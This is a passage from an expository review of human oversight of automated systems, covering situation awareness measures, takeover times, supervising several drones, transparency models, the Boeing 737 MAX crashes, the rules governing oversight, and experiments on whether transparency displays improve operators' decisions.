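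The pilot read the gauge and understood what the reading meant for the drone, but did not foresee how it would affect the mission. A wrong answer at one freeze is weak evidence, because anyone can be wrong once. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers to each question had been enough to compare designs in earlier experiments.

Suppose the experimenter collects 40 answers to each question, and 90% are right for the first, 70% for the second and 35% for the third. Someone who knew nothing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right and a quarter of those with four options. If *s* is the share of right answers and *g* is the share expected from guessing, an estimate of how often the pilots actually knew the answer is

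(*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

This gives 40% for the second question and only 13% for the third. So these pilots usually know the fuel level but rarely know what will happen because of it. A forecast of when the drone will leave would help them more than a clearer fuel gauge.

Endsley recommends choosing the questions at random from everything the operator needs to know. If the experimenter always asked about fuel, pilots would watch the fuel gauges more closely, and their apparent gain in awareness might come from paying less attention to something else. For a similar reason, the experimenter shouldn't freeze the simulator at predictable times.

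Endsley also tested whether freezes affect performance. Six former fighter pilots flew a total of 90 simulated combat missions, sometimes knowing there would be no freeze and sometimes knowing there might be one. They shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft either way, and the number of times they were shot down did not differ significantly.

SAGAT has other limits. An experimenter can't freeze a real flight, and the questions test memory, even though a pilot who can find a drone's fuel level in one second has little need to remember it. Francis Durso and colleagues addressed this with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the displays stay on and the experimenter measures how quickly the operator answers. The questions still take some of the operator's attention and may prompt them to look at something they would have overlooked.

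A questionnaire such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is easier to use, but people can't report what they don't know they have missed. Daronnat and colleagues had 180 people defend cities from missiles in an online game, each with one of six displays. Among people without an automated aiming aid, those who saw the machine's planned sequence of targets hit 59% of the threatening missiles, compared with 74% for those who saw threats marked by priority. But the six groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own awareness. The ratings may still have been accurate, because the planned sequence could have made aiming harder without making people less aware.

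### How many seconds does it take?

An operator may learn everything on the list, but too late. Researchers have studied this problem most in automated driving, where a driver who has been reading or watching a film may get an alert to take over.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed 25 studies in 2017 and found that drivers took about three seconds on average to respond to a request to take over from an automated car. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone or looking at another task.

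Takeover times measure when drivers take control, not when they understand what is happening. In a 2017 experiment, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants marked where the other cars were and how fast they were going. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

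At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 300 feet in three seconds and more than 2,000 feet in 20. A driver who responds in three seconds may therefore drive for a while with only a partial picture of the traffic. The clips may not match real driving closely, because participants watched them without having to steer, but they show why a fast response is poor evidence that a driver is ready.

Drivers also take longer to resume control when there is no emergency. In a simulator experiment that Eriksson and Stanton reported with their review, some took more than 20 seconds. An average response time is therefore a bad basis for a warning that has to work for everyone.

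The warning has to leave enough time for the operator to understand the situation, decide what to do and do it. Suppose a pilot needs 15 seconds to understand what a drone has found and 5 to choose an order, and the drone needs 10 to carry it out. That makes 30 seconds. If two aircraft are approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, the drone has to alert the pilot while they are still ten miles farther apart than they will be when the order has to take effect. If it can't detect the other aircraft that early, it needs permission to do something safe by itself. (Auto-GCAS solves the same problem by not waiting for the pilot at all.)

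### Supervising several machines

A pilot with four drones would need to know 28 things, the seven items on the list for each drone. Nobody can watch all of these at once, so the pilot also needs to know which drone to look at next.

Researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed in 2003. If *N* is how long a machine can run without attention and *I* is how long the operator needs to deal with it, then

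fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1

If each drone can run for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the formula gives seven drones, because the pilot can deal with the other six while one runs.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell argued in 2008 that this estimate is too high because it leaves out waiting. A drone may wait because the pilot is busy with another one or hasn't noticed it needs help. The pilot may also need time to remember what a drone was doing before giving it an order. If these delays add ten seconds for each drone, fan-out falls from seven to four, because 60/20 + 1 = 4. Even four would leave the pilot no time to fly their own aircraft.

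The average also does not show the worst moments. If rough water affects the radar of all four drones, they will all need attention at once, and three will have to wait.

A machine can help by directing the operator's attention. The system Smith and Schnell tested did this for pilots who had to do other combat tasks while monitoring an AI that appeared to fly their aircraft. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked with and without the system. When it was on, trust and task performance rose and workload fell.

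The result is encouraging for pilots who must also watch several drones, although the pilots in the experiment monitored only their own aircraft. A SAGAT-style test of what the pilots knew, or a count of the AI errors they caught, would make it more convincing, because a pilot who does better at other tasks may be dividing attention more efficiently or may be neglecting the AI. An attention system also creates a risk that pilots will stop looking at anything it doesn't point out.

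### Is lost awareness a cause or only a label?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that situation awareness, like complacency, is a "folk model", a familiar term that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. If an investigator says that a crew crashed because they lost situation awareness, and the only evidence of this is the crash, the explanation is circular and cannot be proved wrong.

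This objection partly applies to the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who counted some operator errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of low situation awareness. An experiment coded this way can't show that low awareness caused the errors.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can check situation awareness, an operator's knowledge of a changing situation, against the facts and measure it separately from the operator's choices and performance. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that the concept helps designers choose remedies. For example, a pilot who doesn't know that a drone is leaving needs different help from one who knows but is too busy to replace it.

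The charge of circularity doesn't hold when researchers measure awareness separately, as Endsley and Kiris did. Their measurements don't prove that poor awareness caused their participants' slow decisions, since full automation could have caused both. The charge still applies to an accident report that uses the term "situation awareness" without saying what the crew failed to know. Saying that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* "lost situation awareness" explains very little. It is more useful to say that they thought the GPS was receiving satellite signals when it was estimating the ship's position, because the NTSB could investigate that mistaken belief and a designer could try to prevent it.

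Other researchers accept the concept but disagree about where awareness is located. Stanton and colleagues proposed in 2006 that it belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. A drone may have data on its fuel level, the pilot may know the plan, and an air battle manager may know which other aircraft could take over. No one needs to know everything if each piece of information reaches whoever needs it in time.

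That describes a team at work well, and it would spare the pilot from memorising 28 facts. But if the pilot has to take over from a drone, the drone's information helps only if the pilot can get it before acting.

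## Which beliefs and intentions should the machine show?

A pilot who may have to take over from a drone needs facts that only the drone's software holds, such as what it has taken a radar contact to be and where it will turn next. The case for displaying them runs like this:

1. The operator must be able to step in before the machine does harm.
2. To step in early enough, the operator has to predict what the machine will do.
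3. The machine's past behaviour does not show what it will do in a new situation.
4. So the machine must show what it takes to be true and what it is going to do.

Past behaviour is a poor guide to a machine's beliefs and intentions because the same action can have different causes. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, imagines a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. Someone who sees only the hovering can't tell whether the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, in which case nothing is wrong, or trying to return to base, in which case it may have a fault. According to *Robot transparency trust and utility*, people who aren't specialists find it hard to work out a robot's reasoning just by watching it, and even its designers have trouble finding faults that way.

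A machine's past behavior is still a useful guide in familiar conditions. If a drone has turned for home at 28% fuel on 200 flights, it will probably do so on the next one. Operators don't always have to predict a machine's behavior in detail. If the software keeps a drone inside a marked area, a pilot who knows nothing about its plans can be fairly sure that it won't cross a border.

The argument fails if the machine acts faster than a person can respond, because the operator can't step in before the harm. Suppose a drone starts jamming a radar half a second after detecting it. If the radar is friendly, the pilot can't prevent the mistake, whatever the drone displays. Somebody has to prevent it beforehand by limiting where the drone may jam or by leaving the function off. Information about how the drone identifies radars would help with that decision only if it came before the flight. The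 U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) accepts that a machine may sometimes take over automatically when time is very short or lives are in imminent danger, but requires human decisions on the use of force.

Even a slower machine has to keep to its displayed plan long enough for the operator to respond. In the earlier example, 30 seconds passed between a drone's alert and a completed order. If the drone revises its plan every ten seconds, the pilot may be responding to a plan it has already dropped.

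The argument also assumes that the display matches what actually drives the machine. Designers can help to ensure this by having the display read the same data as the software that steers the drone. (A later section asks whether it holds for AI agents that explain themselves in words.)

### What a machine believes and intends

Here, a machine's belief is a stored estimate of the world that its software uses to choose actions. Its intention is the plan it will keep carrying out unless something makes it stop. Neither definition requires the machine to have a mind. In this sense, the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS unit had a false belief about the ship's position, and the autopilot steered by it.

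Computer scientists have built software around this distinction. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, desires are the goals the software might pursue, and intentions are the ones it has committed to. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) summarises a 1995 account of these agents by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff. In their account, the agent updates its beliefs from sensors, messages and inference, then selects a goal and carries out a plan to achieve it.

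Suppose a drone's desires are to watch the northern sector, stay out of range of enemy missiles and get home. These can conflict, so the pilot couldn't tell from a list of them what the drone will do. Its intention might be to watch the north until its fuel falls to 28% and then go home.

The pilot also needs to know what would make the drone abandon its plan. In 1991, Rao and Georgeff described agents with different degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent continues until it believes it has succeeded, while a single-minded one also gives up if it believes success is impossible. A drone following an aircraft into thick cloud might therefore keep searching or turn back. The pilot could predict which from a display that reads "Following contact 3; will turn back if lost for 60 seconds", but not from one that reads only "Following contact 3".

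Some machines have no plan that a display could show. A neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into steering commands may not store a plan in any form that engineers can find. Designers can build such a machine to plan explicitly, or they can add separate software that predicts its actions, though those predictions may be wrong.

### Three levels for one change of route

The most influential scheme for deciding what to display is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which applies Endsley's three levels to a machine. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, also based it on BDI agents and on Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. Level 1 shows what the machine is doing and plans to do, level 2 shows why, and level 3 shows what it expects to happen and how uncertain those predictions are.

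Suppose a drone watching the northern sector suddenly turns west. Its display might read like this:

| Information | What the display might read |
|---|---|
| Level 1: actions and plans | Flying west around the island, then returning to the northern sector |
| Level 2: reasons | Enemy radar on the island covers the old route. The western route is out of its range |
| Level 3: predicted outcomes | North unwatched for 4 minutes. Will land with 12% fuel |
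| Uncertainty | Radar last detected 40 minutes ago. Fuel at landing could be 7–17% |

Suppose the pilot has just heard that friendly aircraft destroyed the radar. Level 1 alone would show the drone leaving, but the pilot couldn't tell that its reason was out of date. With level 2, the pilot can correct the false belief and send the drone back.

If the radar is still there, the predicted outcomes become more useful. The pilot can send another drone north for the four minutes. And if the squadron requires drones to land with at least 10% fuel, the pilot can see that this one might not, because the forecast is 12% but the fuel could be as low as 7%.

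An operator can use one SAT level without the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the machine's proposed action and its likely result. That would save time, but in this example it would also hide the mistake about the radar.

The model has no separate level for beliefs. The table includes the drone's belief about the radar because it is the reason for the turn. But a false belief can be dangerous before it changes the machine's plan. If the drone mistakes an approaching aircraft for a wave, it will carry on as before and have no new action to explain. The designers of one experimental display dealt with this by putting some beliefs at level 1. The basic display for their small robot, which carries supplies for an infantry squad, included what the robot had perceived around it. This seems safer, although a pilot with four drones couldn't read everything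 they had perceived. The most useful beliefs to show are those that would change a decision if they were wrong.

### How to show a plan and its uncertainty

Much of this information can be shown without words. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell in which an icon's size shows how soon a vehicle could reach a target and its opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the job. An operator could then see at a glance that the software had passed over the closest vehicle for lacking the right equipment.

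Displayed intentions are especially important when the operator loses contact with the machine. For this case, the same proposal marks on a map where contact was lost, where the drone was going, where its programming will take it now and where it will go if contact returns. The pilot can't check any of this with the drone, so the display must already have the drone's plans for a lost link.

Uncertainty is harder to show because people misread very high and very low probabilities. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but it raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest showing ranges or pictures instead of single numbers, though they admit the evidence on the best method is unclear.

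They also recommend that military displays show the chance of success, because people tend to take greater risks when they think about a choice in terms of losses. This advice is a little uncomfortable because a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure mean the same thing, so a designer who picks the wording to influence the pilot is making part of the pilot's decision. The display could show both figures in little extra space.

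Chen and colleagues point out that trust should fall if a display shows that the machine is unreliable. The next section covers experiments on whether these displays improve operators' decisions.

### What the machine knows about the operator

The SAT model grew partly out of earlier work by Joseph Lyons, who later studied whether fighter pilots' distrust spreads from one drone to others. Lyons listed four kinds of information that a robot should give people:

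- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and how it will treat people, including whether it might ever override an order.
- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its abilities and its errors.
- The analytical model covers how it makes decisions.
- The environment model covers what it has understood about its surroundings, such as the terrain, the weather and any threats.

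Operators can learn some of this in training instead of seeing it on a screen during a mission. Lyons suggests that training is important for the intentional and analytical models. For example, a pilot can learn before a flight that a drone combines satellite pictures with data from ground sensors. If the pilot then hears that an enemy has tampered with the ground sensors, they will know to doubt the drone's conclusions.

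Lyons also wanted robots to show what information they had about people. A teamwork model covers which jobs belong to the person and which to the robot, and a human state model covers whether the person is tired, overloaded or upset. A robot that detected an overloaded operator might offer to do more by itself.

A machine can also misunderstand what the operator is trying to do. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) attributes many automation-related airliner accidents in the 1990s to crews and flight computers having different goals. The crew might be trying to land while the computer was trying to abandon the landing and climb. This happened at Nagoya in 1994, when a China Airlines crew accidentally selected the climb mode and then tried to continue their approach. The autopilot raised the nose while the pilot pushed it down, and 264 people died in the crash.

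*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extended the SAT model to deal with such conflicts. In the two-way version, the person and the machine share their goals, reasons and predictions with each other. The infantry robot did a little of this by displaying its estimate of what nearby soldiers were doing, so they could see if it was wrong.

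The drone's display might read "Your priority: protect the tanker". If the pilot's priority has changed to rescuing a crew that has been shot down, the pilot can see at a glance why the drone's next suggestion will be useless. But someone has to tell the drone what the pilot's priority is, and a pilot in combat has little time to type. Jessie Chen acknowledged in a US Army Research Laboratory statement, *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), that two-way transparency can be hard to achieve in real time. If the drone infers the pilot's goal instead, the pilot has to check one more belief that may be false.

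### Showing intention through movement

A machine can also show where it is going by the way it moves. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable robot motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what people expect if they already know the robot's goal. Legible motion lets people who don't know the goal work it out quickly.

These can conflict. Suppose a drone is heading for a tanker 40 miles north and 10 miles west of it, and an observer thinks it may be heading for a ship 40 miles north and 10 miles east. The most predictable route is a straight line to the tanker, but for the first few miles that line is fairly close to the route to the ship.

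Dragan and colleagues modelled an observer who assumes that robots usually take efficient routes. In a simplified version, with both goals equally likely at the start, the probability of each goal is proportional to

*e*^(−*x*)

Here *x* is the number of miles that the route so far would add to the shortest trip to that goal. The table compares two routes at the point where the drone has flown 10 miles north. By then the straight route has taken it 2.5 miles west, and the wide route, which swings west early, has taken it 6 miles west.

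| Route | Extra miles if the goal is the tanker | Extra miles if the goal is the ship | Probability that the goal is the tanker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the tanker | 0 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Wide to the west | 0.7 | 4.4 | 98% |

So by flying 0.7 miles farther on a 41-mile trip, the drone makes its goal much clearer to an observer. The exact percentages depend on how strongly the observer expects the drone to fly efficiently, but exaggerating the turn helps whenever the observer expects some efficiency.

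Legible movement is probably more useful for a car approaching a pedestrian than for a drone that the pilot sees only as a symbol on a map. A message giving the drone's destination would be quicker and clearer. Legible movement works without a radio link, but an enemy can read it too.

### What disclosure can't fix

The Defense Science Board identified six barriers to trust in autonomous systems, including conflicting goals. Showing the machine's beliefs and intentions would help with some of these barriers more than others.

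| Barrier | Would showing beliefs and intentions help? |
|---|---|
| The machine senses and reasons differently from people | Partly, though its reasons may still be hard to follow |
| It lacks awareness of itself or its surroundings | Not with problems it hasn't detected |
| People can't easily observe, predict, direct or audit it | Yes for observing and predicting, but directing it requires controls and auditing it requires records |
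| People and machine don't understand their common goals | Yes, especially if both show their goals |
| The interface is ineffective | Only if the new information is easy to use |
| The machine changes as it learns | Partly, because the operator can see the current plan, but experience of the old behaviour may mislead |

The most serious limit of showing a machine's beliefs is that the machine may not detect its own faults. If a drone hasn't detected that its radar is faulty, it will display a false belief with no sign of doubt. The operator can catch the error only by comparing the belief with another source, such as a second sensor.

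### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software acted on a false belief. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The software, called MCAS, was much simpler than a drone's. It estimated the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, known as the angle of attack. If the angle was too high while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

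Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report that the sensor that MCAS used on the Lion Air flight was miscalibrated and read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. If a pilot corrected the movement, MCAS started again five seconds later. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea.

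The crew could feel the aircraft being pushed down, but nothing in the cockpit showed that MCAS was doing it or why. Their manuals did not explain MCAS either. Meanwhile, the same bad sensor made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and other alerts indicated that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The aircraft should also have displayed "AOA DISAGREE", meaning that the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. But Boeing's software showed this message only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which this one lacked. The Indonesian investigators counted the missing message and the lack of guidance on MCAS among the factors that contributed to the accident.

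Boeing had assumed that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS, because an existing procedure would stop any unwanted movement of the stabiliser, whatever its cause. This is a reasonable objection to the argument for disclosure, since an operator who knows what to do may not need to know why the machine acted. The procedure did work the day before the crash, when another Lion Air crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had the same problem on the same aircraft. They switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely.

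But the procedure works only if pilots recognise the problem in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS movements without simulating the other alerts that a bad sensor would cause. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

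A message giving the false belief, such as "Nose-down trim: high angle of attack, left sensor only", would have given the Lion Air crew a much better chance of finding the cause, though it might not have saved them. After that crash, Boeing and US regulators told airlines about the danger. The crew in the second crash had an explanation for what the aircraft was doing, and Ethiopian investigators reported in 2019 that they did switch off the electric motor. But by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand, and they had too little time to regain control.

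The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore required changes to MCAS and pilot training, as well as better displays, before the aircraft could return to service in 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree by too much. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overpower it. The disagreement message works on every aircraft, and pilots train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

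### What the rules demand

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Operators and commanders must also be trained in what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions.

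The directive doesn't list the beliefs or plans that an interface must show. An interface that showed a drone's current mode and health, but not its reasons or predictions, could arguably comply. The directive relies partly on limits. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Limits like these, if they work, still constrain the weapon when it acts too fast for anyone to step in.

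Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, override it and bring it to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though earlier sections showed that people can know about a machine's errors and still miss them. The article comes closer than the directive to requiring level 2 information, because some outputs are hard to interpret correctly without knowing the reasons for them. It doesn't explicitly require a machine to show what it will do next.

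These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 would not govern the pilot's drones on either date, because the Act excludes AI used only for military purposes. It doesn't apply directly to airliners or cars either, since they have their own EU safety laws, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules on AI under those laws.

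## Does showing them improve the operator's decisions?

A display of a drone's beliefs and intentions improves a pilot's decisions if the pilot accepts more of the drone's good advice and rejects more of its bad advice. A rise in trust doesn't show this, because a display can make the pilot more willing to accept bad advice too.

Suppose a drone makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. A plain display shows only the recommendation. A persuasive display adds a reason that sounds good but doesn't help the pilot tell good advice from bad. An informative display adds a reason that the pilot can check. The results might look like this:

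| Display | Good advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice rejected (of 20) | Right decisions | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64 | 12 | 76 | 1.1 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 4 | 76 | 0.4 |
| Informative | 72 | 16 | 88 | 2.1 |

With the persuasive display, the pilot follows 16 bad recommendations instead of 8. A researcher who counted only right decisions would miss this harm, because their number doesn't change. If the pilot loses ten units by following bad advice and one by refusing good advice, total losses rise from 96 units to 168 with the persuasive display and fall to 48 with the informative one.

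The last column is a measure from signal detection theory. It separates how well people tell good advice from bad from how willing they are to accept advice at all:

*d*′ = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*)

Here *a* is the share of good advice accepted, *b* is the share of bad advice accepted, and *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts 90% of both good and bad advice scores zero, and so does someone who accepts 10% of both.

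Few experiments on transparency report everything needed for this test. Some measure only trust or awareness, and some never give the operator bad advice to reject.

### Choosing plans for a team of vehicles

The most favourable evidence comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants gave orders to a team made up of different types of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent offered two plans and marked one as its top recommendation. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block.

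The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. An operator who always followed it would have been right only 62.5% of the time.

With more transparency, operators performed better, trusted the system more and rated it as more usable. Response times did not increase, and neither did workload, which was measured both objectively and by asking participants. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses.

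The kind of error the agent made may have helped. If a plan fails because the agent doesn't know what the commander wants, an operator who does know can see what is missing from the agent's reasons. Displaying reasons would help less with errors the operator has no independent way to detect.

In 2024, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues published an experiment with a similar task, in which people chose an uncrewed vehicle for each mission with an automated aid's help. The aid was right 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. Greater transparency made decisions faster and more accurate and lowered reported workload. It also kept people from rejecting too much of the less reliable aid's good advice, but did not stop them from following the more reliable aid's bad advice. The latter result matters for drones because an air force will presumably want them to be right much more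 than 65% of the time.

### Watching an infantry robot

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory ran several experiments with the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated supply-carrying robot for infantry squads described in the previous section. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched the robot move along its route on a display and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw only its current status. A second group also saw the reasons for its choices, in the form of the parts of the terrain that helped or hindered it. A third group saw all of this plus the robot's predictions and its uncertainty.

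The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw status and reasons without predictions. The third group's trust may have stayed level because its display also showed what the robot was unsure of, which would be a sensible response. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the experiment shows such displays could improve trust and awareness, but their awareness results don't support this. With about 15 people in each group, a simple comparison between two groups would be significant only if they differed by at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

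A larger experiment with the same robot did find a benefit. In 2017, Anthony Selkowitz, Shan Lakhmani and Jessie Chen had 60 people monitor the robot while looking out for threats. Those with more informative displays were more aware of what the robot was doing and trusted it more, without reporting a higher workload.

Participants in these experiments watched the robot but did not have to accept or reject its advice, so the results measure what people knew rather than how well they decided.

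### A convoy and its detours

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) counted how often people followed bad advice. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city, riding in one vehicle and supervising a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from their commander.

When the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as dense fog or heavy traffic, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour. Messages from the commander showed whether the hazard was still there. If it had cleared, the correct choice was to stay on the original route. Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour, and two of the six suggestions in each mission were wrong.

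The researchers divided 60 people into three groups of 20. One group got only the suggested detour in RoboLeader's messages. Another also got the reason for it, and a third got the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one, four or six hours.

| What the message contained | Bad suggestions accepted (of 6) | People who accepted none of them (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Detour only | 3.25 | 2 |
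| Detour and reason | 1.14 | 9 |
| Detour, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 6 |

Participants who were shown only the detour accepted 54% of the bad suggestions, no better than chance. Also showing the reason cut this to 19%, but adding the age of the information raised it to 44%. Both changes were statistically significant.

The reason probably helped because participants could check it against other information. If RoboLeader suggested a detour because of fog and the commander had just reported that the fog had lifted, the mistake was obvious. The age of the information is harder to use. A six-hour-old report of fog may well be out of date, while one of a roadblock may still be accurate, and RoboLeader gave no guidance on how to tell. The researchers concluded that this kind of ambiguous information encourages complacency.

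They had also predicted that too much information would overload people, but the evidence fits ambiguity somewhat better than overload. In her dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) reports that access to RoboLeader's reasoning did not increase workload or response times.

"Complacency" may be too harsh a word for some of these errors. The researchers had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. Participants therefore had little reason to expect harm from a needless detour, and those who were unsure what a six-hour-old report meant might reasonably choose it.

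The table also covers only the bad suggestions. Participants who saw reasons rejected about two more bad suggestions than participants who did not. They therefore made more correct decisions overall, unless they also rejected at least two more of the 12 good suggestions.

In a second experiment, the map showed hazards on both the original route and the detour. RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how often people followed bad advice, though telling them how old the information was again appeared to encourage it. People rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions than in the first experiment, whatever its messages contained. One explanation is that the map already gave them most of what they needed to judge a suggestion. If so, a designer who can give pilots a better picture of the airspace may not need to explain the drone as much.

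### An autopilot that gave no warning

An experiment at Georgia Tech shows what can happen when a machine doesn't display a fact the operator badly needs. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 people in a simulated aircraft cabin. An automated pilot flew the aircraft along a coast while each participant classified ships as friendly or hostile. Hostile ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons.

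The researchers compared two versions of the automated pilot. One followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer it around hostile ships by setting new waypoints. The other avoided the ships by itself, using control barrier functions, which limit how fast the aircraft may approach a danger zone. The permitted speed of approach falls as the aircraft gets closer and reaches zero at the edge of the zone. The software looked for the smallest change to the planned flight that kept the aircraft within this limit for every hostile ship.

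With few ships, the aircraft took almost no damage with either version. With many ships, the self-avoiding version greatly reduced the damage, although missions took longer. But with that many ships, the software sometimes couldn't find a solution that satisfied all the limits. The aircraft then kept flying into the danger zone and gave no warning. If participants didn't notice and change course in time, the aircraft was damaged.

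This experiment did not compare more and less transparent displays, so it can't show that a warning would have helped. But the failure occurred at an identifiable step in the software, where a designer could add an alert such as "No safe route found". A participant busy with the ships would have been much more likely to respond to that alert than to notice the aircraft flying a little too close to one of them. In interviews, some participants complained about the system's lack of transparency.

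The researchers also report that participants were less aware of the situation with the self-avoiding version when there were many ships. After the flight, 44.4% answered a question correctly, compared with 70.3% for the version that followed a fixed pattern. But their examples suggest that the questions were different, so the gap may only mean that one was harder. With the fixed pattern, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared, and an answer that was off by one may have counted as right. With the self-avoiding version, they had to say which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships.

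### Twenty-four Army aviators

The strongest case against transparent displays comes from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, which also ran the earlier study of 17 aviators. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators averaging about 2,600 flight hours did the same four kinds of desktop task at once (tracking, fuel management, warning lights and radio calls).

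This time the automation was adaptive, taking on tasks when the aviator had too much to do and giving them back when the aviator had too little. The researchers had modelled 192 combinations of tasks in advance, so the software could estimate the aviator's workload at each moment from what was happening on the screen. The automation did each task about as well as a novice, or slightly better.

The researchers varied whether the software was transparent and whether handoffs were voluntary. In the transparent conditions, an extra panel showed the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, and let the aviator adjust some of the software's decision-making. The opaque conditions had no such panel. With voluntary handoffs, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. With forced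 handoffs, the software made the change, and the aviator could neither refuse it nor automate anything else. Every aviator did a ten-minute session in each of the four combinations.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and lowered both comprehension and projection, Endsley's second and third levels of situation awareness. They also conclude that voluntary handoffs preserved comprehension and improved trust calibration. Of the four combinations, they rank an opaque display with voluntary handoffs best and recommend it as the default for Army aviation.

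The paper's own averages, some of which are in the table below, contradict part of this. The researchers reversed the signs of the task scores before their analysis so that higher numbers would mean more workload. The table shows the scores with their original signs.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the session (of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
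| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score (higher is better) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension score (of 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection score (of 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

On these figures, projection was much better with the transparent display (an average of 0.63) than with the opaque one (0.29). Multitasking was also better, and the aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed. Only comprehension was lower with the transparent display, as the researchers claim.

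The workload finding depends on how this contradiction is resolved. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between the two displays, and by the paper's description of its scoring, both were better with the transparent display. The table may be mislabelled and the text right, or the researchers may have overlooked a reversed sign when they interpreted their analysis. The text is also inconsistent, since the researchers credit transparency with "supporting projection" in their conclusion. Until someone corrects the table or the text, this study is weak evidence that transparency makes operators busier or less able to look ahead.

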